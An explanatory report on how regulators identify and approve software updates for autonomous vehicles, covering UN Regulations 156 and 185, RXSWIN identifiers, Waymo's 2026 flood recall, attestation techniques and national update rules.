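# Overseeing autonomous vehicle software versions, and what roadside communication standards can contribute

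## How autonomous vehicles are regulated and why their software keeps changing

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together do all the driving under stated conditions. The best-known examples are robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers hail through an app. The combined robotaxi fleet of China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035.

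Vehicle regulation developed around machines that change little after they leave the factory. An engineer who has crash-tested one car can infer a good deal about the next ten thousand of the same model, both now and in five years. That inference is weaker for an ADS because its driving behaviour depends on software that the maker can replace overnight, usually through an over-the-air update (a software change sent to the vehicle by wireless link). An update may change how the car brakes for a cyclist or steers round a row of cones, even though its number plate and sensors stay the same. An approval or a crash record therefore describes one software version, meaning one identifiable release of the driving software, which may no longer be on the road when someone reads the document.

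### What counts as an ADS

The standard definition of an automated driving system (ADS) comes from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. The British standards body BSI adapts it in its glossary entry *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), which defines an ADS as hardware and software collectively capable of performing the "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a UN working paper listed on the GlobalAutoRegs website, describes that task as the real-time operational and tactical functions that driving requires. Steering and braking are operational functions, while deciding when to change lane or give way is a tactical one. The task does not include choosing the destination.

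J3016 sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to regulators. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human has to watch the road and handle whatever the system misses. The UN text on these driver control assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, describes them as supporting the driver, not replacing them. From Level 3 upwards, the system is an automated driving system (ADS). A report to Congress by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) explains that such a vehicle either has no human driver or has one with no driving-related tasks while the ADS is engaged. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 system would also be able to drive anywhere a person could.

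The FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention, although they remain responsible. Manufacturers also update driver assistance software over the air, but a car that needs constant human supervision is not an autonomous vehicle.

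Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. One robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of a single city, at up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather short of heavy snow. In the UN definition, as given by GlobalAutoRegs, an ODD belongs to a feature of the ADS, so one car could have different ODDs for its motorway and parking features. A safety claim about an ADS means little without its ODD, since the same software may work very well on a dry motorway but be untested in fog.

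### What an update can change

NHTSA's report to Congress divides an automated driving system into sensors, perception, localization, planning and execution. Engineers commonly add prediction, and most systems also depend on stored maps and on settings that enforce the operating limits. Handling a lane closed with cones requires nearly all of these.

Perception software identifies objects from camera, radar and laser signals, and a new release might recognise a cone lying on its side that the old one missed. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, such as whether the worker beside the cones will step into the road. Planning selects a path and a speed, including whether to cross a solid line to get round the obstruction. The map shows the lanes and signs as they were at the last survey, which in this case is wrong. Operating limits keep the vehicle within its ODD by restricting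 which streets it can use, how fast it can travel and how much rain it can drive in. Changing one of these limits can allow the vehicle onto roads where its software has never been used, even if the code stays the same.

A change to one part of the software also affects how other parts behave. If an update lets the perception system detect pedestrians half a second earlier, the planner will brake earlier too, even though its own code is unchanged, and the car behind may have less warning than before. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the road.

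Some newer systems replace the separate parts with a single AI model that performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. Japan discussed this "end-to-end" approach in an October 2026 paper for the UN drafting group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan credited it with flexible responses to traffic and with lower costs, since it relies less on high-definition maps. Japan was concerned that outsiders have little view of how the model reaches a decision, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a behaviour and may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. The approach also complicates the oversight of versions, because a maker that retrains the model cannot limit the regulator's review to a single changed module.

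Manufacturers release new software when they repair faults, close security holes, open service in new cities, adapt to new sensors or retrain models on what the fleet has encountered. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, argue that static, one-time approval is poorly suited to systems whose behaviour changes in this way. That is a fair criticism of a single test before sale, but most regulators have some way to review a system again. They differ in who must start the review and when.

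### Three ways of regulating, and who holds which power

Under type approval, an authority permits the sale of a vehicle type once the maker has shown that it meets the rules. Much of the world does this under a 1958 UN agreement. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva, writes the regulations, and national authorities apply them. A maker takes its vehicle to one authority, which assesses it directly or through a designated testing body, called a technical service. Other countries applying the same regulation then recognise the result, so manufacturers can work to a common set of rules, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) notes. This means that each country relies on another's judgement. While WP.29's working party on automated vehicles was drafting the new ADS rules,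 Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also covered those that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Australia belongs to the agreement but issues no type approvals. Approval for sale does not include permission to drive, because traffic law remains national.

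The United States belongs to a different UN agreement, of 1998, and uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Those standards predate driverless cars and, as Ahsan and colleagues note, do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, particularly vehicles with an ADS. The agency's main powers apply after deployment. It can investigate defects, it requires companies to report certain crashes under a standing order, and it oversees recalls. A recall, in US law, is a manufacturer's formal declaration and correction of a safety defect. The correction can be a software update, as it has been in recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The maker of an ADS therefore needs no federal permission to release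 a new version, and NHTSA may learn what that version does wrong from a crash report or from the company's own recall filing.

Operating permits fill part of the gap in some US states. A permit authorises a company to run vehicles on public roads, often within a given area or for a given service. Of the ten jurisdictions that Ahsan and colleagues compared, California had the most elaborate scheme as of January 2026. A robotaxi company there needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the vehicle and its technology, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger service. Separate permits cover testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment. To carry passengers commercially, a company must document its ODD, submit a passenger safety plan and show 30 days of prior road testing in the state. Because authorisation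 depends on the ODD, a company must return to the regulator if the ODD changes materially. The comparison does not list a new software release, by itself, as a trigger for this in California. Requirements elsewhere are much lighter. Texas has required a state authorisation since September 2025, Arizona accepts a written statement from the company, and Georgia requires little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law.

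A robotaxi company in San Francisco answers to NHTSA for defects, the DMV for the technology and the CPUC for the taxi service. The city's crews close lanes and its police direct traffic, but the city has very little authority over how the software responds to them. Texas, Pennsylvania and Arizona go further and bar local governments from regulating the vehicles.

### Where the new UN rules stand

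On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first worldwide rules for ADS, in two votes on sets of requirements that The Straits Times describes as identical. One vote created UN Regulation No. 185, for type approval under the 1958 agreement. More than half of that agreement's 62 parties took part, and the vote was unanimous. The other vote created a Global Technical Regulation, now No. 26, under the 1998 agreement. Thirteen countries voted for it, including the United States, Canada and China. Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a drafting group co-chair's report to WP.29, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

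The two instruments have very different legal force. Once No. 185 is in force, an authority can grant approvals under it that other parties applying it must recognise. The Global Technical Regulation does not provide for mutual recognition and binds nobody until a country writes it into domestic law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a text, and a party that decides it cannot do so explains why to WP.29 in writing. China is drafting mandatory national standards that build on the global text and add more detail for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The June vote has not given the United States a binding ADS standard. NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary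 ADS guidance, with comments due to close a year later.

No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The parties have six months to object after being notified of the draft. The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and records that the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, received the draft on 28 July. If more than one-fifth of the parties object, which on a count of 62 means at least 13, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of the six months, around 30 January 2027. No. 185 therefore could not take effect roughly a month after the vote, as UN News expected of the rules in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A blocking minority seems very unlikely after a unanimous vote. The EU has its own type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission (2022)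 laid down four years before the UN vote.

The UN text will keep changing. A second phase of drafting opens in The Hague on 7 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its terms of reference include plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. A regulator reviewing a past approval will need to know which edition of the rules the approval was based on, as well as which software it covered.

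### The roadside, and what a regulator has to know

Most of the information about an ADS passes between the vehicle and its maker, over a link that the maker controls. Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) is a separate channel that carries direct radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users, typically over a few hundred metres. A roadside unit is a fixed radio beside the road, often on a traffic-signal pole, that exchanges these messages with passing vehicles. It can broadcast the timing of a signal or the position of a closed lane, and it can receive what vehicles transmit about their movement. Road authorities can own and run these units, which is why V2X attracts interest as an oversight tool. The UN rules place the duty to monitor and report on the manufacturer, which can meet it through its own data link without using roadside radios. ERTICO's *UNECE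 adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) goes further than the rules do when it treats their emphasis on monitoring, software updates and event reporting as a sign of how critical V2X connectivity will be.

If a robotaxi drives past a police officer's raised hand a few hours after an update, the regulator has to establish whether the car was still in the configuration that somebody judged safe. A configuration is the software version together with the hardware, map data and operating limits used with it. The regulator needs to know which configuration was judged safe and which one the car had at the time of the incident, with stronger evidence for the latter than the manufacturer's word. The UN system's RXSWIN, an identifier that the manufacturer defines for the software relevant to an approval, may help with part of this. If the two configurations differ,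 the regulator also needs to know what changed and whether anyone with the power to refuse the change reviewed it before the car went back on the road.

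## Identifying the software a vehicle is running

Countries that use type approval trace vehicle software mainly through UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), in force since January of that year. It applies to any car, lorry, trailer or tractor that permits software updates, whether or not the vehicle can drive itself. It requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its update procedures and an approval for each vehicle type.

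### What Regulation No. 156 requires

The certificate covers the software update management system, which is a company's procedures for preparing, issuing and recording updates. An approval authority or its technical service audits these procedures, and the certificate lasts three years at most. The authority can recheck the procedures at any time and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the rules. The certificate's expiry does not by itself cancel existing vehicle approvals. Before approving a vehicle type, the authority or technical service tests a sample vehicle to check that the maker has implemented the measures it documented.

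RXSWIN stands for "RX Software Identification Number", where X is the number of a UN Regulation. R79SWIN, for example, identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval under Regulation No. 79. One car can therefore have several of these identifiers, and the software behind each may run on several electronic control units, the small computers that manage functions such as braking. An outsider who reads an identifier from a car has to look up what it refers to.

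For every RXSWIN, the manufacturer must keep an auditable register of all the relevant software before and after each update. The register gives each item's version and integrity validation data, such as a hash, a short string computed from a file that will be different if anyone alters the file. The manufacturer also documents the hardware, software versions and system parameters of each approved system before and after an update. It lists the target vehicles and confirms that the update is compatible with their last known configuration. That check is limited because a car that has been out of contact for a month may not have the software shown in the records.

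An inspector can read the RXSWIN from the vehicle itself, because it must be accessible at least through the on-board diagnostics (OBD) port, where garages plug in their fault readers. The authority can then ask the manufacturer for the register entry, which lists the software versions and hashes for that identifier. UNECE includes recalls, market surveillance and periodic technical inspection among the purposes for such requests. A manufacturer that does not store RXSWINs on its vehicles must make the software versions themselves readable through the port, declare them to the approval authority, and update the declaration whenever a version changes.

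Routine inspection also raises the problem of who may see the data. In an earlier WP.29 debate recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom agreed in principle that software information should be available at periodic inspections, but wanted confidentiality and data security issues settled first.

For an ADS, the main weakness of the RXSWIN is that it has to change only when a software change leads to a new approval or an extension of the existing one. A release that changes how the car passes a cyclist, but needs no extension, can keep the same RXSWIN, so two cars with the same identifier may run different code. The register should list both releases, but the inspector still has to find out which one the car is running. The Regulation requires the manufacturer to have a process for checking a car's component versions against the RXSWIN, but it does not give the inspector an equivalent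 check at the port.

### The 2025 amendments and the disputes that followed

The original text applied the identifier rules where a vehicle type "uses RXSWIN", so a type could do without one. A supplement to Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also allowed a different identification system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). An April 2024 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) would have made the RXSWIN mandatory and let countries phase out first registrations of vehicles without one by 2028.

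In November 2025 WP.29 adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation No. 156, in effect a new edition, with revised provisions on the RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) records that 42 of the 43 parties present voted in favour and none against. At the same session WP.29 revised Annex 7 of its Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles (R.E.3), a common reference text for the UN Regulations. The annex now contains the definitions of software identification numbers, so individual Regulations can refer to it instead of including their own.

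Annex 7 also has a model paragraph about testing, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025). It requires the manufacturer to give the technical service enough information, such as software versions and system parameters, to identify the exact configuration of hardware and software that affects performance in an approval test. The technical service appends this information to the test report. For an ADS, this record may be more useful than the RXSWIN because it identifies the configuration that was tested.

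The annex has little practical effect until individual Regulations adopt it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to amend 13 of them, including No. 157. Approval forms would give the relevant RXSWIN information and state whether the vehicle stores the identifier. The working party on automated vehicles discussed the plan in September 2026 and postponed some of the text to its next session. Later changes, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, would remove a requirement for systems under Regulation No. 157 to comply with the 01 series or a later edition of No. 156.

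Carmakers are unenthusiastic about adding RXSWIN provisions to each Regulation. In February 2026 their international body, OICA, questioned whether the provisions would add anything and warned of circular references to No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September it objected that more than 100 Regulations would need amending, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026). The amendments would take a lot of work, and WP.29 has set no deadline. But if an approval form lacks the identifier, an inspector in another country cannot match a car to its approval without asking the manufacturer.

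The 01 series also left doubt about when a maker must assign an RXSWIN. According to a paper for the UN task force on software updates, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a maker that wants to update vehicles already registered needs a separate RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update process. The paper exempts approvals for systems whose software the maker does not plan to update, but those plans can change after the car is sold.

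The same paper proposes deleting the duty to declare every version change, on the grounds that makers will already declare their software versions under the new Annex 7 provisions. This works only if makers keep the Annex 7 declaration current. A declaration made at approval would be out of date after the first update that needed no extension of the approval. If a robotaxi model receives frequent releases, the authority's file could soon list a version that no car is running.

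### What authorities can look up in DETA

Approval authorities share documents through DETA, a secure internet database hosted by Germany. GlobalAutoRegs' *What is DETA?* (2026) says it holds notices of approval, extension, refusal and withdrawal, along with test reports and related papers. By June 2026, 23 authorities had uploaded about 132,000 approvals. GlobalAutoRegs reports that DETA first stood for "Database for the Exchange of Type Approval Documentation", but that the group running it agreed that month to change this to "Data Exchange for Transport Authorities".

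An official in one country can use DETA to find out whether an authority elsewhere approved a vehicle type, and whether it later extended or withdrew that approval. If the planned changes to the approval forms are adopted, the official could also match an RXSWIN read from a car to the corresponding approval. The documents in DETA describe vehicle types, so they do not show which updates a particular car has installed. The manufacturer keeps the register of component versions. Only registered users can access DETA, and manufacturers and technical services have to apply through their approval authority. In March 2026, the group was still discussing guidance on data exchange for ADS vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Exchange for Type Approvals* (2026).

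Sometimes two authorities hold different parts of the evidence. Germany reported a case where one authority certified a maker's management system and another granted the type approval, which caused problems for assessment and enforcement. It proposed that a single authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have major consequences for makers that use several authorities, and suggested rules on exchanging information in the short term, according to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs.

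### How Waymo identified its software in a recall

Manufacturers self-certify their vehicles in the US, so there is no approval for an RXSWIN to refer to. NHTSA can ask for a software version in a crash report, but in a recall it relies on the manufacturer's description of the defective product. That description can be imprecise. For its 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo identified the product in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as its fifth- and sixth-generation ADS as it was before operational changes made on 20 April 2026. It left the part number blank and gave no software version.

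Waymo also determined that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, using its own information about the software on each vehicle and which vehicles could operate without a driver. The count is probably right, since Waymo owns all the vehicles, but the filing contains no identifier that NHTSA could use to check the count against them.

The recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but carried on. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy used weather-related operational controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was higher. Waymo decided on a recall four days later and filed the report on 6 May, while it was still developing a final remedy.

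The description of the interim remedy mentions no change to how the ADS responds to water. A car running the same driving release on 19 April and 21 April would presumably have made the same mistake on either day once it reached a flood, but the new limits made it less likely to reach one on the later date. A release number would not have shown that difference in behaviour. Even a complete reading of the car's computers might miss it if some of the weather controls run in the company's dispatch system.

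Regulation No. 156 counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, which could include changes to operating limits stored on the car. But the RXSWIN would stay the same unless the change led to a new or extended approval.

### An example with 24 configurations

Suppose a robotaxi company runs two vehicle models, A and B. Because it is partway through a staged rollout, each car runs one of three releases, dated 1, 15 and 29 March. Each car also uses one of two map versions, and the company can turn freeway driving on or off for each car. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible configurations. The real number may be lower if, for instance, the newest release works only with the newer map.

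How many of these configurations an RXSWIN can distinguish depends on the approval history. Assume that each model has its own RXSWIN for the ADS, that the approval covered freeway driving from the start, and that only the 29 March release needed an extension. Each model then has one identifier for the two earlier releases and another for the latest. Of these four identifiers, two cover eight of the 24 configurations each, and two cover four each. There would be six identifiers covering four configurations each if every release had needed an extension, and two covering 12 each if none had. The identifier would not reveal the map version or the freeway setting in any of these cases.

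The release date of the software installed on a car shows which of the three releases it is running but leaves eight possible configurations. Knowing the model as well reduces that to four. The date of a crash is much less useful, because cars with all three releases are on the road on 30 March. Waymo could use a single date as a dividing line in its recall because it updated its whole fleet in one day.

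| What the investigator knows | Groups it separates | Configurations left in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the crash | 1 | 24 |
| Release date of the installed software | 3 | 8 |
| RXSWIN, if only the latest release needed an extension | 4 | 8 or 4 |
| Model and release date | 6 | 4 |
| Full configuration record | 24 | 1 |

Suppose a model A car with the 15 March release swerves late at a junction because its older map shows the wrong lane. An investigator who has only the RXSWIN or the release date may blame the release, then find that other cars with the same release handle the junction well. A full configuration record would point to the map. It would need to give the car's hardware, release, map version and operating limits, and when each took effect. A maker that complies with Regulation No. 156 will hold much of this information, but it records it by update and vehicle type,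 and the investigator needs the history of one car.

### From declared to proven identity

Even a full configuration record is a declaration by the manufacturer, and it can be wrong without any dishonesty. If an update fails halfway, Regulation No. 156 requires the vehicle either to restore the previous version or to enter a safe state. If the vehicle restores the previous version and the record is not updated to match, the record will list a release that the vehicle does not have. A workshop may also fit a replacement computer with older software, or an attacker may change the code without changing the stored identifier. Signed updates, secure boot and remote attestation each provide some protection against such errors and attacks.

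Signing an update protects it on its way to the car. The maker computes a hash of the release and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. The car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. After the download, the car computes the hash again, checks the signature and installs the release only if both are correct. Passing both checks proves that someone with the private key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since.

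A valid signature does not prove that the release was installed successfully or that it is the latest. An old release with a known fault still has a valid signature, so an attacker may try to reinstall it. Carmakers can block this with a counter in the car that can only increase, but the counter can also prevent the maker from returning to an earlier version when it needs to. Cars will also accept any software signed with a stolen private key, or the wrong build if the maker signs it by mistake.

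Secure boot checks the software each time a computer starts. The first code to run sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, and it verifies the signature on the next program before running it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. If a check fails, the computer stops or starts a recovery version. A successful start proves that every program in the chain had an acceptable signature when it was checked.

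Secure boot may accept the signatures of several releases, however, so a successful start does not identify which one is running. An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up can change the program in working memory, and a robotaxi may run for many hours before its next restart. Maps and operating limits may also fall outside the chain if the designers chose to load them later. Secure boot also takes place inside the car and, by itself, provides no evidence to anyone outside.

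Remote attestation supplies that evidence. As each program loads, the computer records the program's hash in a protected chip. An outside party, called the verifier, then sends a random number it has never used before, so that the car cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs the recorded hashes together with that number, using a key that should never leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of known releases. If both checks pass, the verifier has good evidence that a computer with that key loaded those exact programs.

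A related kind of reporting already exists in Uptane, which *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) describes as the current industry standard for secure over-the-air updates. Each control unit signs a report containing the hash of its own software, and a central computer in the car combines the reports into one signed manifest. The maker's server compares the manifest with its inventory before deciding which updates to send. The reports are weaker evidence if a control unit's ordinary software computes the hash and can use the signing key, since malicious software could then sign the hash of the version it replaced. A protected chip that records the hash before the software starts makes this much harder.

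Reporting on every control unit also takes time and data. For a car with 100 units, Tangade and colleagues measured a manifest of 98.6 kilobytes that took about 15 seconds to verify. That is a burden for a maker with millions of cars, but not much of one for a regulator examining a single car after a crash. Their own protocol condenses the reports into a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This cut the message to 809 bytes and verification to 2.1 seconds. The protocol deliberately hides configuration details from the server to protect privacy, which would be a drawback for an investigator who needs to know the exact release.

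Physical access remains a threat to all these schemes. Tangade and colleagues consider an attacker who has the car briefly, perhaps at a service station, and extracts a stored key by disturbing a chip's power supply or measuring the signals the chip gives off. Another device could then use the key to answer in the car's place. They also consider an insider at the maker's cloud service who steals the secret values used to set up a proof system and can then forge proofs for the whole fleet.

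A regulator would also need its own access to the evidence, because if the car reports only to its maker, the regulator has to take the maker's word for the result. The regulator could check a signed report itself if it had a trustworthy copy of the car's public key and the correct hashes for each release. The register under Regulation No. 156 could supply the hashes, although the Regulation does not require remote attestation. The report proves the same thing whether it travels by cable, over the maker's data link or by roadside radio.

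Hashes work as identifiers only while the software stays fixed between releases. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governable Individuals* that they fail for robots that keep learning in use, because a hash of the model is out of date after the first change in the field. This would be a problem for an ADS that learned on the road, but not for one that the maker trains centrally and freezes before each release. The paper proposes attaching the robot's identity to a signed statement of what it may do, so that it can learn within those limits but needs the operator's signature to widen them. In the robotaxi example, turning on freeway driving would need such a signature. The proposal depends on a monitor that can reliably judge the effect of each action, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem for unrestricted actions.

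Neither a hash nor a signed limit is evidence that the software drives well. On 20 April 2026, the Waymo car's software detected the flood water, slowed the car down and drove on. If NHTSA had been able to attest the car that day, it would presumably have found genuine Waymo software, correctly signed and unaltered.

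## Deciding whether a new version may go on the road

A regulator that can prove which software release a car is running still has to decide whether to allow that release on the road. It can let the manufacturer issue the release without asking permission, require more evidence first, or require a new approval. An ordinary car model needs this decision every few years, but a robotaxi company may need it several times a month, and the regulator could hardly re-examine the whole driving system each time. Regulators therefore need a rule for sorting updates, and in most places the manufacturer applies it first.

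### The route under Regulation No. 156

UNECE Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to assess and record whether each update could affect a type-approved system, such as the brakes, or anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. The manufacturer must also assess and record whether the update could add, alter or enable functions that were absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle. As part of this assessment, it must consider whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle.

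The *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (Informal Working Group on Cyber Security and Over the Air issues, 2024) is UN guidance that India uses for its own version of the Regulation. Under the manual, if an update does not affect the compliance of any approved system (the manual's example is bug fixes), the manufacturer documents the change and releases it without contacting the authority. If the update "may or will" affect compliance, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the existing approval or grant a new one, and must wait for the answer.

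The guidance defines an effect narrowly, even though "may or will" sounds cautious. The manufacturer must consider whether the update might change the result of the test behind the approval, under the conditions in which that test took place. This works well for brakes, because an engineer can usually tell whether new software will lengthen the stopping distance from a given speed on a dry track.

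It works less well for an ADS. Suppose the approval tests included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van in daylight. A retrained perception network might do just as well in that test but be worse at spotting someone pushing a bicycle at night. On a narrow reading, no test outcome has changed, so the manufacturer need not tell anyone. The guidance also lets the manufacturer describe the change at the level of control design, without the code. A retrained network can have the same design as the old one, with the same inputs and outputs, while every number inside it is different.

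When a manufacturer regularly sends the same kind of update to a system that is not type-approved, the guidance suggests that one record could cover the whole series, and it gives maps as an example. That seems reasonable for a navigation screen, but a robotaxi may use its map to choose a lane, so its manufacturer would have trouble arguing that the map is outside the approved system.

The authority checks these judgements afterwards. It periodically audits a sample of the manufacturer's change records, which must include the reasons for each decision and state whether the manufacturer sought approval. It can also use production checks and market surveillance, particularly where the manufacturer chose not to notify it. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes this audit-based work, which includes interviews, as very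 different from conventional regulation.

An audit of this kind is good at finding a company with poor procedures, but it can easily miss a single bad decision. If a manufacturer has issued 100 updates and misclassified one, an auditor who picks ten records at random has a 10% chance of seeing the mistake. By the time of the audit, the update may have been on the road for a year.

### What Regulation No. 185 requires before release

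Regulation No. 185 will make the driving system itself subject to type approval. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Once it is in force, a manufacturer classifying an update under No. 156 will have to consider how it affects the vehicle's driving as well as its brakes and steering.

To get the approval, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring an ADS. The authority audits this system. The manufacturer also needs a safety case. Under the parallel global text, the safety case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

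The authority can then run confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system description and the safety case, and set them inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. Some tests can be virtual if the simulator is good enough. The manufacturer can show how well its own tests cover the ODD by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of these measures can robustly document coverage alone. If the ADS contributed to a collision during testing, the manufacturer provides evidence of how it dealt with the causes in the final system.

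The guidance adds no obligations to the Regulation. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). No. 185 is due to take effect some weeks earlier, so the first applicants may have to prepare their safety cases from a draft of the guidance.

An update puts all this evidence in doubt. Suppose the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the car yields to cyclists when it turns across a cycle lane, and supports the claim with 4,000 simulated turns, 60 turns on a track and 20,000 miles of city driving. If it collected that evidence with the 1 March release, the 15 March release is a different program, and the evidence may not apply to it. The manufacturer can repeat the tests or argue that nothing relevant has changed. Most of the difficulty in approving updates is in judging that argument.

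The 1958 agreement has a general procedure for changes to an approved system. The manufacturer must promptly report any change to the particulars in its information package, the documents on which the approval is based. The authority may treat the change as a revision, which needs no new tests, or as an extension, which may need them. It may also require a new approval for the vehicle.

Whether a manufacturer must report an update therefore depends on how detailed the package is. A retrained network still fits a package that describes "a neural network that detects pedestrians", but if the package includes the hash of the driving software, every release is a change that the manufacturer must report. In practice, an authority can set its own threshold for updates by choosing how much detail to demand in the first application.

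### What the drafters left for later

In May 2026, shortly before the vote, the drafting group listed subjects for future work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the list includes "System updates and thresholds" under operational implementation, alongside a review of the mutual recognition provisions. It also includes safety case requirements and a standard way of describing an ODD.

Without a common threshold, one country's authority might allow a retrained network based on a two-page record while another demanded new track tests. Other countries applying the Regulation would have to recognise both approvals. Without a standard description of an ODD, two authorities could disagree about whether a manufacturer had extended it.

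In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested an "AI management system", an additional set of company procedures covering training data, model development, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one attraction is that model updates would not need re-approval. This would suit a company that retrains its network every fortnight. It would also make oversight less direct, since officials would review how the company decides that a model is good enough and might never examine the model itself. The proposal would be easier to accept with some evidence that good procedures reliably produce good releases.

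Under another proposal, a manufacturer could apply for a new approval when the rules or the hardware change, separating the software for cars already registered from the software for new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would avoid duplicating tests where possible. Older robotaxis could then keep receiving updates after the manufacturer switched to different sensors for new cars, but the authority would have to track two lines of software.

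### How national rules treat updates

The EU already approves driverless systems under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated valet parking. The application form has entries for the operational design domain (ODD), sensors, maps, software architecture and validation. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's framework law on type approval, the manufacturer must report changes to this information, and the approval authority decides whether to revise the approval, extend it or require a new one.

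EU law defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An authority can judge updates against this fixed standard. But if the approved version was much safer than a human driver, a new version could be noticeably less safe without its risk counting as unreasonable.

The EU also limits how many vehicles a mistake can affect, because its special scheme for these vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that limit with valet parking. It requires the operating manual for a parking system to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. Member States can still regulate how driverless vehicles operate on their roads, so a company may also need national permission.

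In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in its intended locations and circumstances. The safety principles under the Act must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company must ensure that the vehicle still passes this test, a duty that in principle covers every update. The Act does not list updates that need permission and leaves detailed requirements to regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

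China has the strictest written rule. In 2021 its industry ministry, MIIT, barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions through software upgrades without approval. A February 2025 notice from MIIT and the market regulator also requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with MIIT before sending them out. A mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. These rules cover vehicles that MIIT admits to the market, but many Chinese robotaxis have operated under city permits, whose requirements vary.

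California ties its permits to the operational design domain (ODD), as Ahsan and colleagues found, so a company that replaces its perception network for the same streets may not need a new permit. The rule is easy to apply because an official can tell whether a car is on a freeway, but a large change in driving behaviour may reach the streets without state review.

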